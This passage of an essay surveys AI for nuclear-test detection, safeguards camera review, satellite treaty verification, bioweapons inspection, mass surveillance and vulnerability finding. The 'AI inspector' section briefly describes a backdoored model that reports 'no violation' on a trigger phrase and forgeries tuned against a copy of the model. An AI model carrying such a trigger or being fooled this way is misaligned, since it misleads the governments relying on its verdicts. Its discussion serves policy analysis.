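NET-VISA takes its starting odds from a map of past earthquakes, plus a small allowance for events anywhere else. It learns most of the other probabilities, such as the chance that a given station detects an event of a certain size at a certain distance, from the analysts' corrected lists.

A station's failure to detect an event is also evidence. Suppose three stations pick up signals at the right times, and each signal is 20 times more likely if the event is real. Together they multiply the odds that the event is real by 8,000. But if five other stations each had an 80% chance of detecting a real event and none did, each multiplies the odds by about 0.2, which reduces the combined factor to less than 3. Human analysts also treat such gaps as an important sign of a false event, according to *Expert-Guided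 Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026).

Between July 2018 and July 2019, Global Association missed 30% of the events in the analysts' final list, while NET-VISA missed 14%. NET-VISA therefore missed 55% fewer events; *Global Seismic Monitoring* (Arora, Russell and colleagues, 2011) had reported a reduction of about 50%. The comparison somewhat favours NET-VISA, because analysts had added some events to the list after the program proposed them, but NET-VISA also did better in a check against events that seismologists had located independently. More than half of the events that each program proposed did not make the final list, so analysts still have a lot of work to do.

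The finished product improved much less. After analysts began using NET-VISA as a supplement in 2018, their fullest list of events grew by only 4.6%, or about seven events a day, presumably because they had already been finding many of the missing events by hand.

Using a map of past earthquakes could cause NET-VISA to miss an explosion in a place where earthquakes are rare. North Korea's 2013 test lost 12.7 points for its unusual location, but this hardly mattered because it scored 821.5 on the program's logarithmic scale. The penalty would matter more for a small explosion that only a few stations recorded, which is the kind a cheating government would probably attempt.

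According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), member states approved the NET-VISA software in 2025 as the new starting point for analysts' work, 16 years after the project began. But better software cannot make up for a station that sends no data, and the same report describes 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working or were at risk of doing so. It also describes a budget with no nominal growth for 2026 and 2027.

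### The disputed event of June 2020

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test, as JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) recounts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which one of its ambassadors cited this reply in China's defence.

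Eleven days later, CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had in fact detected two very small seismic events that morning, 12 seconds apart, in the region of China's old test site at Lop Nur. The network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not establish their cause. The organisation had encouraged higher expectations in an earlier statement, quoted by Kazakhstan's data centre, KNDC, that the network "can and will detect any" nuclear test explosion.

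The US accusation attributed the weak signal to decoupling, in which a government muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 National Academies report that put the reduction at a factor of 20 to 40 in rock like that at Lop Nur. An explosion of 400 tonnes could then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. But this explanation makes the accusation hard to test, because a mining blast or a small earthquake would also produce a weak signal.

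Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR examined the signal independently. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it tends to produce strong compressional waves, while an earthquake's sliding motion produces more shear waves. The signal had strong compressional waves, but earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

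Narrow software can find events that the standard processing misses. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of data for signals resembling those of 76 past events in the region. The official list had one event there for those days, and Kitov's search produced 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds of the candidates fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial blasts, though analysts would still have to review the candidates. Such matching can lower the detection threshold about tenfold, but it needs a recorded event near the new one. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) points out that this requirement is a serious weakness in a search for secret tests, and proposes a successor to NET-VISA that combines matching with ordinary triangulation.

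A more general AI might extract a little more from the same records, but it still could not tell a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, because the two produce almost identical seismic waves. Detecting radioactive gas or inspecting the site could show which it was. The treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it, including China and the United States.

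### Reviewing camera footage

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and other declared sites to weapons. Euratom inspectors do the same in the European Union. Cameras record the sites between inspections, and people must then review thousands of hours of footage in which little happens.

The European Commission's research service has built a tool to do most of this reviewing. Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can reduce the events needing close review over six months from 700 to 11. Euratom is introducing it across the EU. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), a team that includes IAEA staff, explain the method in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*. A general vision model,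 already trained on other images, turns each frame into a list of numbers, which a small classifier uses to detect relevant activity. Inspectors train a separate classifier for each camera and area of interest because equipment and activities vary widely between sites. To save labour, the software picks out the images most worth labelling and copies their labels to similar ones.

The Joint Research Centre says that the tool still detects everything that matters, but this is hard to prove. By the 3/*n* rule, inspectors would need to see it catch about 300 relevant events without a miss before they could conclude that it misses fewer than 1%, and one camera may take years to record that many. However, the tool only has to detect activity. Inspectors decide whether the activity was innocent, so a government moving fuel illegally would have to hide the movement itself, not just its purpose.

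Researchers are also trying broader models for this job. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes using models that handle both images and text to review footage for the IAEA. These models might spare inspectors much of the work of training a classifier for every camera, but neither they nor the classifiers help where there are no cameras. According to a June headline carried by Arab News (2026), Iran would let inspectors visit its nuclear sites only after a final diplomatic deal.

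### Counting missiles from space

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, propose replacing on-site inspections with satellites. The largest weapons are easy to find this way. Digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, usually in a remote place, and silos look much the same in every country. In 2021 several teams outside government found hundreds of new silos in northern China. It is less clear whether AI could find silos as reliably. Morić and Korda show an algorithm counting and classifying aircraft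 at a Russian air base, but give no error rates for it or for software that looks for missile sites.

Their plan depends on "cooperative technical means", their term for each government helping the other's satellites. The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the other side would open the silo door as a satellite passed over. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would watch the air bases, and an AI would count the bombers. When the sky cleared, sharper optical satellites would read the codes.

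Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass more often than that should catch at least part of the operation. Radar can also detect activity after it has happened. If a truck drives over compacted sand between two passes, it changes the phase of the radar echo, and software can pick out its tracks. Morić and Korda therefore suggest covering the roads around warhead stores with sand.

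Satellites cannot tell whether an object on a missile is a warhead or a decoy, so counting these objects gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Satellites could also miss a few hidden warheads. Morić and Korda argue that large violations would still be visible. They cite a US assessment from January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that satellites alone are enough, because the United States also has spies and intercepted communications.

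More intelligent software could combine satellite images with other evidence to detect, for example, suspiciously frequent "maintenance" at a base, but it would not make a warhead visible through its casing. The larger obstacle is that the plan begins with both governments recommitting to New START's limits. Russia offered in September 2025 to observe them for another year. Guyana Inquirer's *No evidence to support US claim China conducted nuclear blast test* reports that DiNanno called the limits "no longer relevant in 2026" in the week they expired.

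### Why biology is harder

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but has no inspectors. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also promised a meeting of world leaders.

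The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found little substance in Trump's remarks on the subject, which lasted less than two minutes. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised governments to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. They already had a forum for this, a working group that the convention's members set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). As of late 2026, the administration does not appear to have published a design for the AI system or said what data it would analyse.

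Choosing which data to examine is the hard part of verifying a ban on biological weapons. Unlike a missile silo, which is large and has one purpose, a laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria for a weapon can fit inside an ordinary building and use the same fermenters as a vaccine maker. It doesn't need a large stockpile, because it can grow a large quantity from a small frozen sample within weeks. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work with dangerous pathogens for peaceful purposes, so a violation may depend on what the scientists intend. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing the convention, much of it inside supposedly civilian institutes.

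False alarms would be a serious problem even for an excellent detector. Suppose the world has 10,000 facilities capable of such work and five of them are making weapons. An AI that catches 99% of the guilty and flags 1% of the innocent would flag about 105 facilities, 100 of them innocent. With so few known weapons programmes to learn from, real error rates would probably be worse, and nobody could measure them with much confidence. Investigators could clear the innocent facilities by visiting them, but the convention gives nobody a routine right to visit.

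### An AI inspector

A more general AI might resolve an old conflict between inspectors, who need to see a great deal, and governments, which do not want them to learn secrets. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads by the bumps they made under a cover. Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on one American missile might conceal more than the eight warheads it was supposed to carry.

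Two governments could use an AI to inspect a suspected weapons laboratory while revealing almost nothing about its other work. They might install the AI on a sealed computer at the site and give it the notebooks, emails, purchase records and video. It would report only whether it had found evidence of a violation, and the governments would then destroy the computer. A human inspector could not provide the same secrecy, because they can't forget what they have read. Narrow software could not do this job well either, because the decisive clue might be a mismatch between an order for growth medium and the vaccine production described in an email.

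This is a good argument for generality, particularly in biology. It is a weaker argument for superintelligence, because a general-purpose model with broad expert knowledge could do much of the reading. It does not justify autonomy beyond the ability to search the records.

For warheads, a narrower device may be enough. Morić and Korda list "template matching" detectors among the technologies that US officials have considered. Such a detector compares an object's radiation with a reference, and designers can restrict its display to whether the two match. The device is simple enough for both sides to take apart and examine, unlike a large neural network. Whoever trained the network could have taught it to report "no violation" whenever a particular phrase appeared in the files, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that phrase.

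Each government could bring its own AI instead, but the inspected side would worry that the other government's AI was leaking secrets through its answers. Restricting the AI to "yes" or "no" helps only if it answers few questions, because 20 such answers can distinguish among about a million possibilities.

The inspected government could also deceive an honest AI. It might forge the records, or do the weapons work in another building and leave out that building's records. If it had a copy of the model, it could test forgeries on it until they passed. A more intelligent AI would be better at spotting inconsistencies, but it would still need evidence from outside the files, such as swabs from the fermenters or observations from unannounced visits. Even human inspectors on site had trouble getting such evidence. Under New START, a base had an hour after an inspection was announced before it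 had to lock down, and US inspectors saw Russia use that time to move mobile launchers out.

Finally, any government can refuse to believe the AI's verdict. Keeping the AI secret makes this worse, because the accuser could not publish the evidence and the accused could say that the machine was faulty or rigged. Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* argues that major powers won't accept serious limits on their activities in space unless they can verify compliance independently, so an agreement can cover only what the least capable major party can check. An AI inspector that only one country knew how to build would not give the others that independent verification. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto action there.

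A treaty could instead use the AI's verdict to trigger a visit by human inspectors. An innocent government could then clear its name, and a refusal would be informative, since Morić and Korda consider unwillingness to cooperate a better sign of cheating than what inspections usually find. Governments would have to agree to the visits in advance, which the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have so far failed to do.

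## Surveillance to prevent mass-destruction attacks

Arms-control treaties restrain governments, but they do little to stop a lone attacker or a small group. Today such people can't kill on the scale of a nuclear war, because the weapons are too hard to make. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what governments would have to do if that changed.

### The urn of inventions

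Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent anything. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example is an atomic bomb that is easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries, or keep the method secret for long. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a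 million would carry out such an attack whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population or something equally bad, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

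Surveillance of citizens would help mainly against weapons that individuals can make. It would do little about a technology that gave an advantage to whichever state struck first. It would fail even against individuals if some countries refused to take part.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to an officer at a monitoring station, who decides what to do. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the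 officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that if this surveillance cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world GDP, and savings on ordinary policing might cover the expense. For 8 billion people, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or 1.6 cents per person per hour. That is too little to pay human watchers, so AI would have to do nearly all the screening.

Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance, but that other considerations might outweigh it, and he does not conclude that anyone should build the system. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, described his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote", though its author accepted a reader's objection that this overstated Bostrom's position. Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority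 impose its views, and make everyone more guarded and conventional.

He also warns that a dangerous discovery might leave governments only hours or days to react, while the panopticon would take years to build. Governments could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but he acknowledges that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on at any time.

### Eight million false alarms

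The AI in the panopticon needs to recognise suspicious activity in video and sound, which seems to be a task for a narrow classifier. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an attack, and that a classifier flags 99.9% of them and 0.1% of innocent people. It would flag 999 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so only about one flag in 8,000 would be correct.

Lower false-alarm rates improve the odds as follows:

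| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Plotters flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 999 | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | 999 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 8 million | 1,000 | 999 | About 1 in 2 |

Bostrom imagines that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Meeting even that standard would require cutting the original classifier's false alarms by a factor of 80.

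However, a flag in the panopticon leads to further investigation, not automatic imprisonment. If the classifier raised 8 million false alarms every day and an officer needed ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, a large workforce but one the world could afford. A second check that was just as accurate, and made its mistakes independently, would cut the 8 million false alarms to 8,000. In practice the reduction would be smaller because the two checks would share some mistakes. For example, a chemistry teacher preparing a demonstration might look suspicious to both.

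Missed plotters are a more serious problem. If the classifier has a 99.9% chance of catching each of the 1,000 plotters, it has only a 37% chance of catching them all (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). One missed plotter might destroy a city with Bostrom's easy nuclear weapon, and one would be enough to devastate civilisation with a pathogen capable of killing billions. For a 99% chance of catching everyone, the system could miss no more than about one plotter in 100,000. A second check makes this target harder to reach, because it will clear some real plotters along with the innocent.

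### Too few plots to learn from

Developers could measure the false-alarm rate because innocent people are plentiful. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 8 million, they would need to test the classifier on about 24 million innocent people without a single false alarm. But to confirm that it missed fewer than 0.1% of plotters, they would need to test it on about 3,000 real plotters, and it would have to catch every one.

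The same shortage makes the classifier hard to train. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) compares terrorism with credit-card fraud. Fraud models learn from many thousands of known cases a year, while major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and differ in planning and execution. The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) adds that a company can usually find out whether a fraud alarm was right and improve its software, whereas investigators rarely know for certain who in a database is a terrorist.

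Software could instead flag anything unusual. But most unusual behaviour is innocent, and an attacker who knows about the software can try to behave normally.

Jonas and Harper also describe an experiment from the days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, searched American records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous included five of the hijackers. The other 99.6% of the list was wrong, and Asher drew it up when everyone already knew what kind of attack to look for.

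The National Research Council concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It was more positive about software that helps analysts search for patterns they already have reason to suspect. Even if attackers learn to avoid those patterns, they have to switch to methods they have not tried. The council was sceptical about reading intentions from behaviour. It found good evidence that physical signs can reveal simple emotions, weak evidence that they can reveal deception, and none that they can reveal terrorist intent.

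Taipale (2007) did not share this pessimism. In testimony to the US Senate, partly in response to Jonas and Harper, he argued that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that controls such as tamper-proof audit records could protect privacy.

The panopticon would also have better data than the records of purchases, travel and phone calls that these critics mainly wrote about, because a freedom tag would film the weapon being built. If a bomb required a strange arrangement of glass and metal, developers could stage thousands of examples and train a narrow classifier to recognise it. This might work well, but only if the developers already knew about the weapon and few innocent activities looked similar. Growing bacteria for a weapon, for example, can look much like growing them for a vaccine.

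### Predictive policing

Police forces have tried to predict ordinary crime, which offers far more data than terrorism. In 2013 Chicago's police gave district commanders a list of the 426 people whom a statistical model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model counted how many people someone had been arrested with, and how many others those people had been arrested with. Each commander decided what to do about the people on the list.

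*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by the research organisation RAND, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city's homicide trend did not change. Saunders and colleagues think some officers probably used the list to find suspects after shootings rather than to prevent shootings.

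The model did find people at higher risk. According to slides from a National Academies event, 3 of Chicago's 405 homicide victims over the evaluation period were on the list. This means 1 in 142 listed people was killed, compared with about 1 in 6,700 of Chicago's 2.7 million residents. Listed people were nearly 50 times as likely to be killed, although three deaths are too few for a precise figure. The list was still nearly useless for deciding whom to watch, because it missed more than 99% of the victims and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed.

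John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the failure more on how the police carried out the programme than on predictive policing itself (Fortune, 2016). His defence is reasonable, since the police had no clear plan for helping the people on the list. But a worldwide surveillance system would depend on thousands of local police forces to act on its warnings, and many would respond badly.

Other software predicts where crimes will happen rather than who will be involved. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. Police had not patrolled the predicted locations,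 so patrols cannot have prevented the predicted crimes, though some crimes may have gone unreported.

The evidence on predicting where crime will happen is mixed. Saunders and colleagues describe one field experiment in which software chose high-risk places better than human analysts did, and extra patrols there reduced crime. Some of the researchers had developed the software. A second experiment, which predicted high-risk blocks, found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary crime mapping. Both experiments dealt with crimes that happen every day, in cities with years of records. Software that looks for a new kind of mass-destruction plot would have much less data to learn from.

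### Models that read context

A general-purpose model could remove many false alarms. If a classifier flagged someone for asking about explosives, the model could read the rest of the conversation and find that the person was writing a novel. It could also read foreign languages, check whether a purchase fitted someone's job and explain to an officer why a flag might be wrong. A narrow classifier could save money by screening everyone first and passing only the flagged cases to the general model.

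The model would still need to be extremely accurate. For half of the people it flagged to be real plotters, it would have to clear all but 1 in 8,000 of the original 8 million false alarms while keeping almost every real plotter. When SecureBio gave suspicious genetic sequences to language models, the work for human reviewers fell by about 80%. A similar reduction here would leave 1.6 million innocent people under suspicion. A more intelligent model could do better, but it could not find evidence that a careful plotter never left. Some attackers also decide late, and until then there is no plan to discover.

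Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, warn that switching from narrow to general models also makes errors harder for police to detect. A narrow classifier gives a limited set of answers, so developers can count its mistakes and check whether they fall more heavily on one ethnic group. A general model can write a persuasive analysis in which every fact is correct but an important one is missing, and a human reviewer may approve the conclusion because it reads well. Relins and Birks recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose models in policing until there is better evidence. Their objection is weaker when the model only has to answer yes or no, because testers can score those answers, but there are still few real plots to test it on.

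General models look more useful for following up existing leads. Jonas and Harper point out that American agencies knew before September 2001 that two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had links to al-Qaeda. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego phone book. Several hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers or credit cards, so finding one could have led investigators to others. A model could now make those connections in minutes, but it would have been little help without better cooperation. The CIA did not tell the FBI when it learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and in August 2001 the FBI assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

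The same ability to connect records makes it easier to watch people who are not suspected of anything. In February 2026 this led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Amodei argued that the government could already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was partly over whether existing law is enough of a limit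 when AI can extract so much more from data that agencies may lawfully obtain.

### Watching materials instead of people

Governments can avoid much of this difficulty by watching the things an attacker needs. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium work without monitoring physicists' private communications. For biology, Bostrom suggests tracking key materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, monitoring their work, and having a few closely supervised companies make DNA for everyone else. One part of this approach, screening DNA orders, is already in use.

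These controls make each flag more likely to be right by reducing the number of people under scrutiny. Suppose that 100,000 people have access to the equipment for a particular weapon and ten of them are plotting to use it. The classifier that was right once in 8,000 flags would, on average, catch all ten and flag about 100 innocent people. One flag in 11 would be right, and investigators could interview everyone on the list within days.

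Controls on materials also intrude less on private life. The National Research Council considers judging people's intent from their friends, reading and web searches much more subjective, and a greater threat to privacy, than judging their capability from evidence such as suspicious purchases or training. An unexplained order for a dangerous pathogen is enough reason to visit the customer, without examining what they read.

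This approach works only if somebody knows what to control. It would fail against Bostrom's bomb of glass, metal and batteries, because everyone already has the ingredients. It also becomes weaker as equipment gets cheaper and spreads to more people. Bostrom therefore regards such measures as sensible first steps that cover only some of the possible black balls. Total surveillance covers more of them in principle, but its classifiers would also have to recognize unfamiliar weapons.

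### The danger of permanent tyranny

A permanent dystopia would be an existential catastrophe, so a panopticon could cause the kind of disaster it was built to prevent. Even if it eliminated all of the 1-in-30 risk that Ord estimates for engineered pandemics, it would increase existential risk overall if it created a greater than 1-in-30 chance of permanent tyranny. It would probably eliminate much less, because some of the pandemic risk comes from states and laboratory accidents rather than lone attackers.

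Bostrom suggests safeguards he calls "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He also argues that a carefully designed system, built in calm times, might keep a frightened government from building a worse one after an attack. That is possible, but the safeguards would have to survive every future government, including one that controlled all the bodies whose permission it needed.

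Using only narrow AI does not solve this problem. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin assumes that nobody can make superintelligence safe and asks how narrow AI could stop people from building it. In his scenario, an intelligence agency in a nuclear superpower, most likely the United States or China, uses narrow AI for tasks such as code-breaking and war planning until it has a decisive advantage over every other country. The agency then takes over the world and sets up an "AI Police" to watch for unauthorised AI research, biological threats and nuclear weapons.

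Turchin calls this solution "dangerous but realistic" and does not recommend it. He would prefer that countries form a committee through the United Nations to prevent global risks, though he thinks it would still need an AI police force. A superpower that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and one that succeeded might become a corrupt dictatorship. It might also be too cautious about advanced AI to notice new dangers, or develop such AI and face the original problem of controlling it. Turchin's scenario is speculative, but no step in it requires AGI, so a ban on general AI would not by itself prevent it.

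More autonomy would make the panopticon more dangerous. It would speed up the response to an attack that someone could prepare in minutes, but most plots take long enough for an officer to look at the evidence. Officers can also check the government's power by refusing an order, warning a target or telling a journalist what they have seen. Bostrom notes that a centralised AI police force might reliably suppress any resistance, and a ruler who had one would no longer need the officers' cooperation.

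## Defending software and cryptography

Most of the defences described so far depend on software. An attacker who broke into a DNA company's computers could switch off its screening program, and one who broke into a laboratory could steal the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. Software security also provides the strongest case for general AI. The best tools for finding asteroids and forecasting storms are narrow, but in 2026 general-purpose models found thousands of security flaws that specialised tools had missed.

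### What the older tools miss

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its developers never intended, such as reading someone else's files. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. Developers have long searched for vulnerabilities with two kinds of narrow tool. A static analyser searches code for risky patterns without running it, such as copying data into a fixed space without checking that it fits. A fuzzer runs the program repeatedly on random or slightly altered inputs and records any that make it crash.

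Static analysers raise many false alarms because they often can't tell whether an attacker could reach the suspicious line. Fuzzers raise few, but they test only the code that their inputs reach. If a program reads the rest of a file only when the first four bytes have one particular value, a random input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching it. Modern fuzzers improve the odds by keeping any input that reaches new code and altering it further.

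A fuzzer that watches for crashes also misses flaws that don't cause one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes such a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate a bank's website uses to prove its identity. A program that accepts a forged certificate keeps running normally, so noticing the problem requires some understanding of what certificates are for. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, found the flaw and wrote an exploit for it.

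### Language models working with fuzzers

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), systems in DARPA's contest a decade earlier used narrow techniques on simplified programs, which ran on an artificial computer architecture. In the new contest's final in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (2026), and the teams could not intervene once the round began.

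ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43. DARPA puts these rates at 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The final's slides, in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, use a larger total of 70 known flaws, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for such flaws, all in Java programs and none in C.

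DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but that figure counts finding and patching a flaw as separate tasks, and several teams could succeed at the same one. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws. That is still cheap compared with the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

ATLANTIS, the winning system, combined language models with fuzzing, static analysis and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats an input as an unknown and solves for a value that reaches a chosen line of code. A language model can read a program and suggest inputs that should get past its early checks, while a fuzzer quickly tries thousands of variations. A crash then confirms that the flaw is real. Language models accounted for 23% of the competing teams' spending, and the rest paid for ordinary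 computing. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes the next step, in which language-model agents write patches for the flaws that a fuzzing service finds.

The systems remained useful after the contest. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in important software, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

### What general-purpose models found

Newer models needed less of this machinery. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software without custom prompts or specialised security tools. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, the model worked much as a human researcher would, for example by studying an old fix and searching for the same mistake elsewhere.

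Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Nobody had trained Mythos Preview specifically for this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026) attributes its skill to general improvements in understanding code and reasoning. This is the best evidence that generality helps, though it doesn't show how much generality is necessary. A model with the same programming skill and little knowledge of biology or politics might have found the same flaws. Still, software is a broad domain. Anthropic has published flaws in programs for reading documents, managing health data and controlling industrial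 equipment, each with its own rules about what counts as a mistake.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no remaining flaws, whereas testing can only find flaws. Someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do, and then a proof that the code satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof.

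Formal verification used to be slow. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4, a secure operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is about 435 lines of code per person per year. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this work because a made-up step does no harm, since the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

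Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from 239 existing fuzz tests. Each test runs part of a library on random inputs, and Claude proved that no input below 64 megabytes could make it crash. Testing could never establish this, because a fuzzer that tried a billion inputs a second would need 38 million years to try every ten-byte input. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

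Claude's proofs are somewhat weaker than the comparison with seL4 suggests. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs rule out crashes and similar errors. A library could be proved free of those errors and still accept forged certificates. The proofs also assume a model of RISC-V, a chip design much less common than the x86 design used in most servers. However, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for a complete x86 program.

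Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. In an example from jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a tester ran a verified program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application's own code, but found two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover.

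This is an unusually safe way to use a powerful model, because people can rely on a simple, narrow checker and read the specification themselves instead of trusting Claude's reasoning.

### Finding weak cryptography

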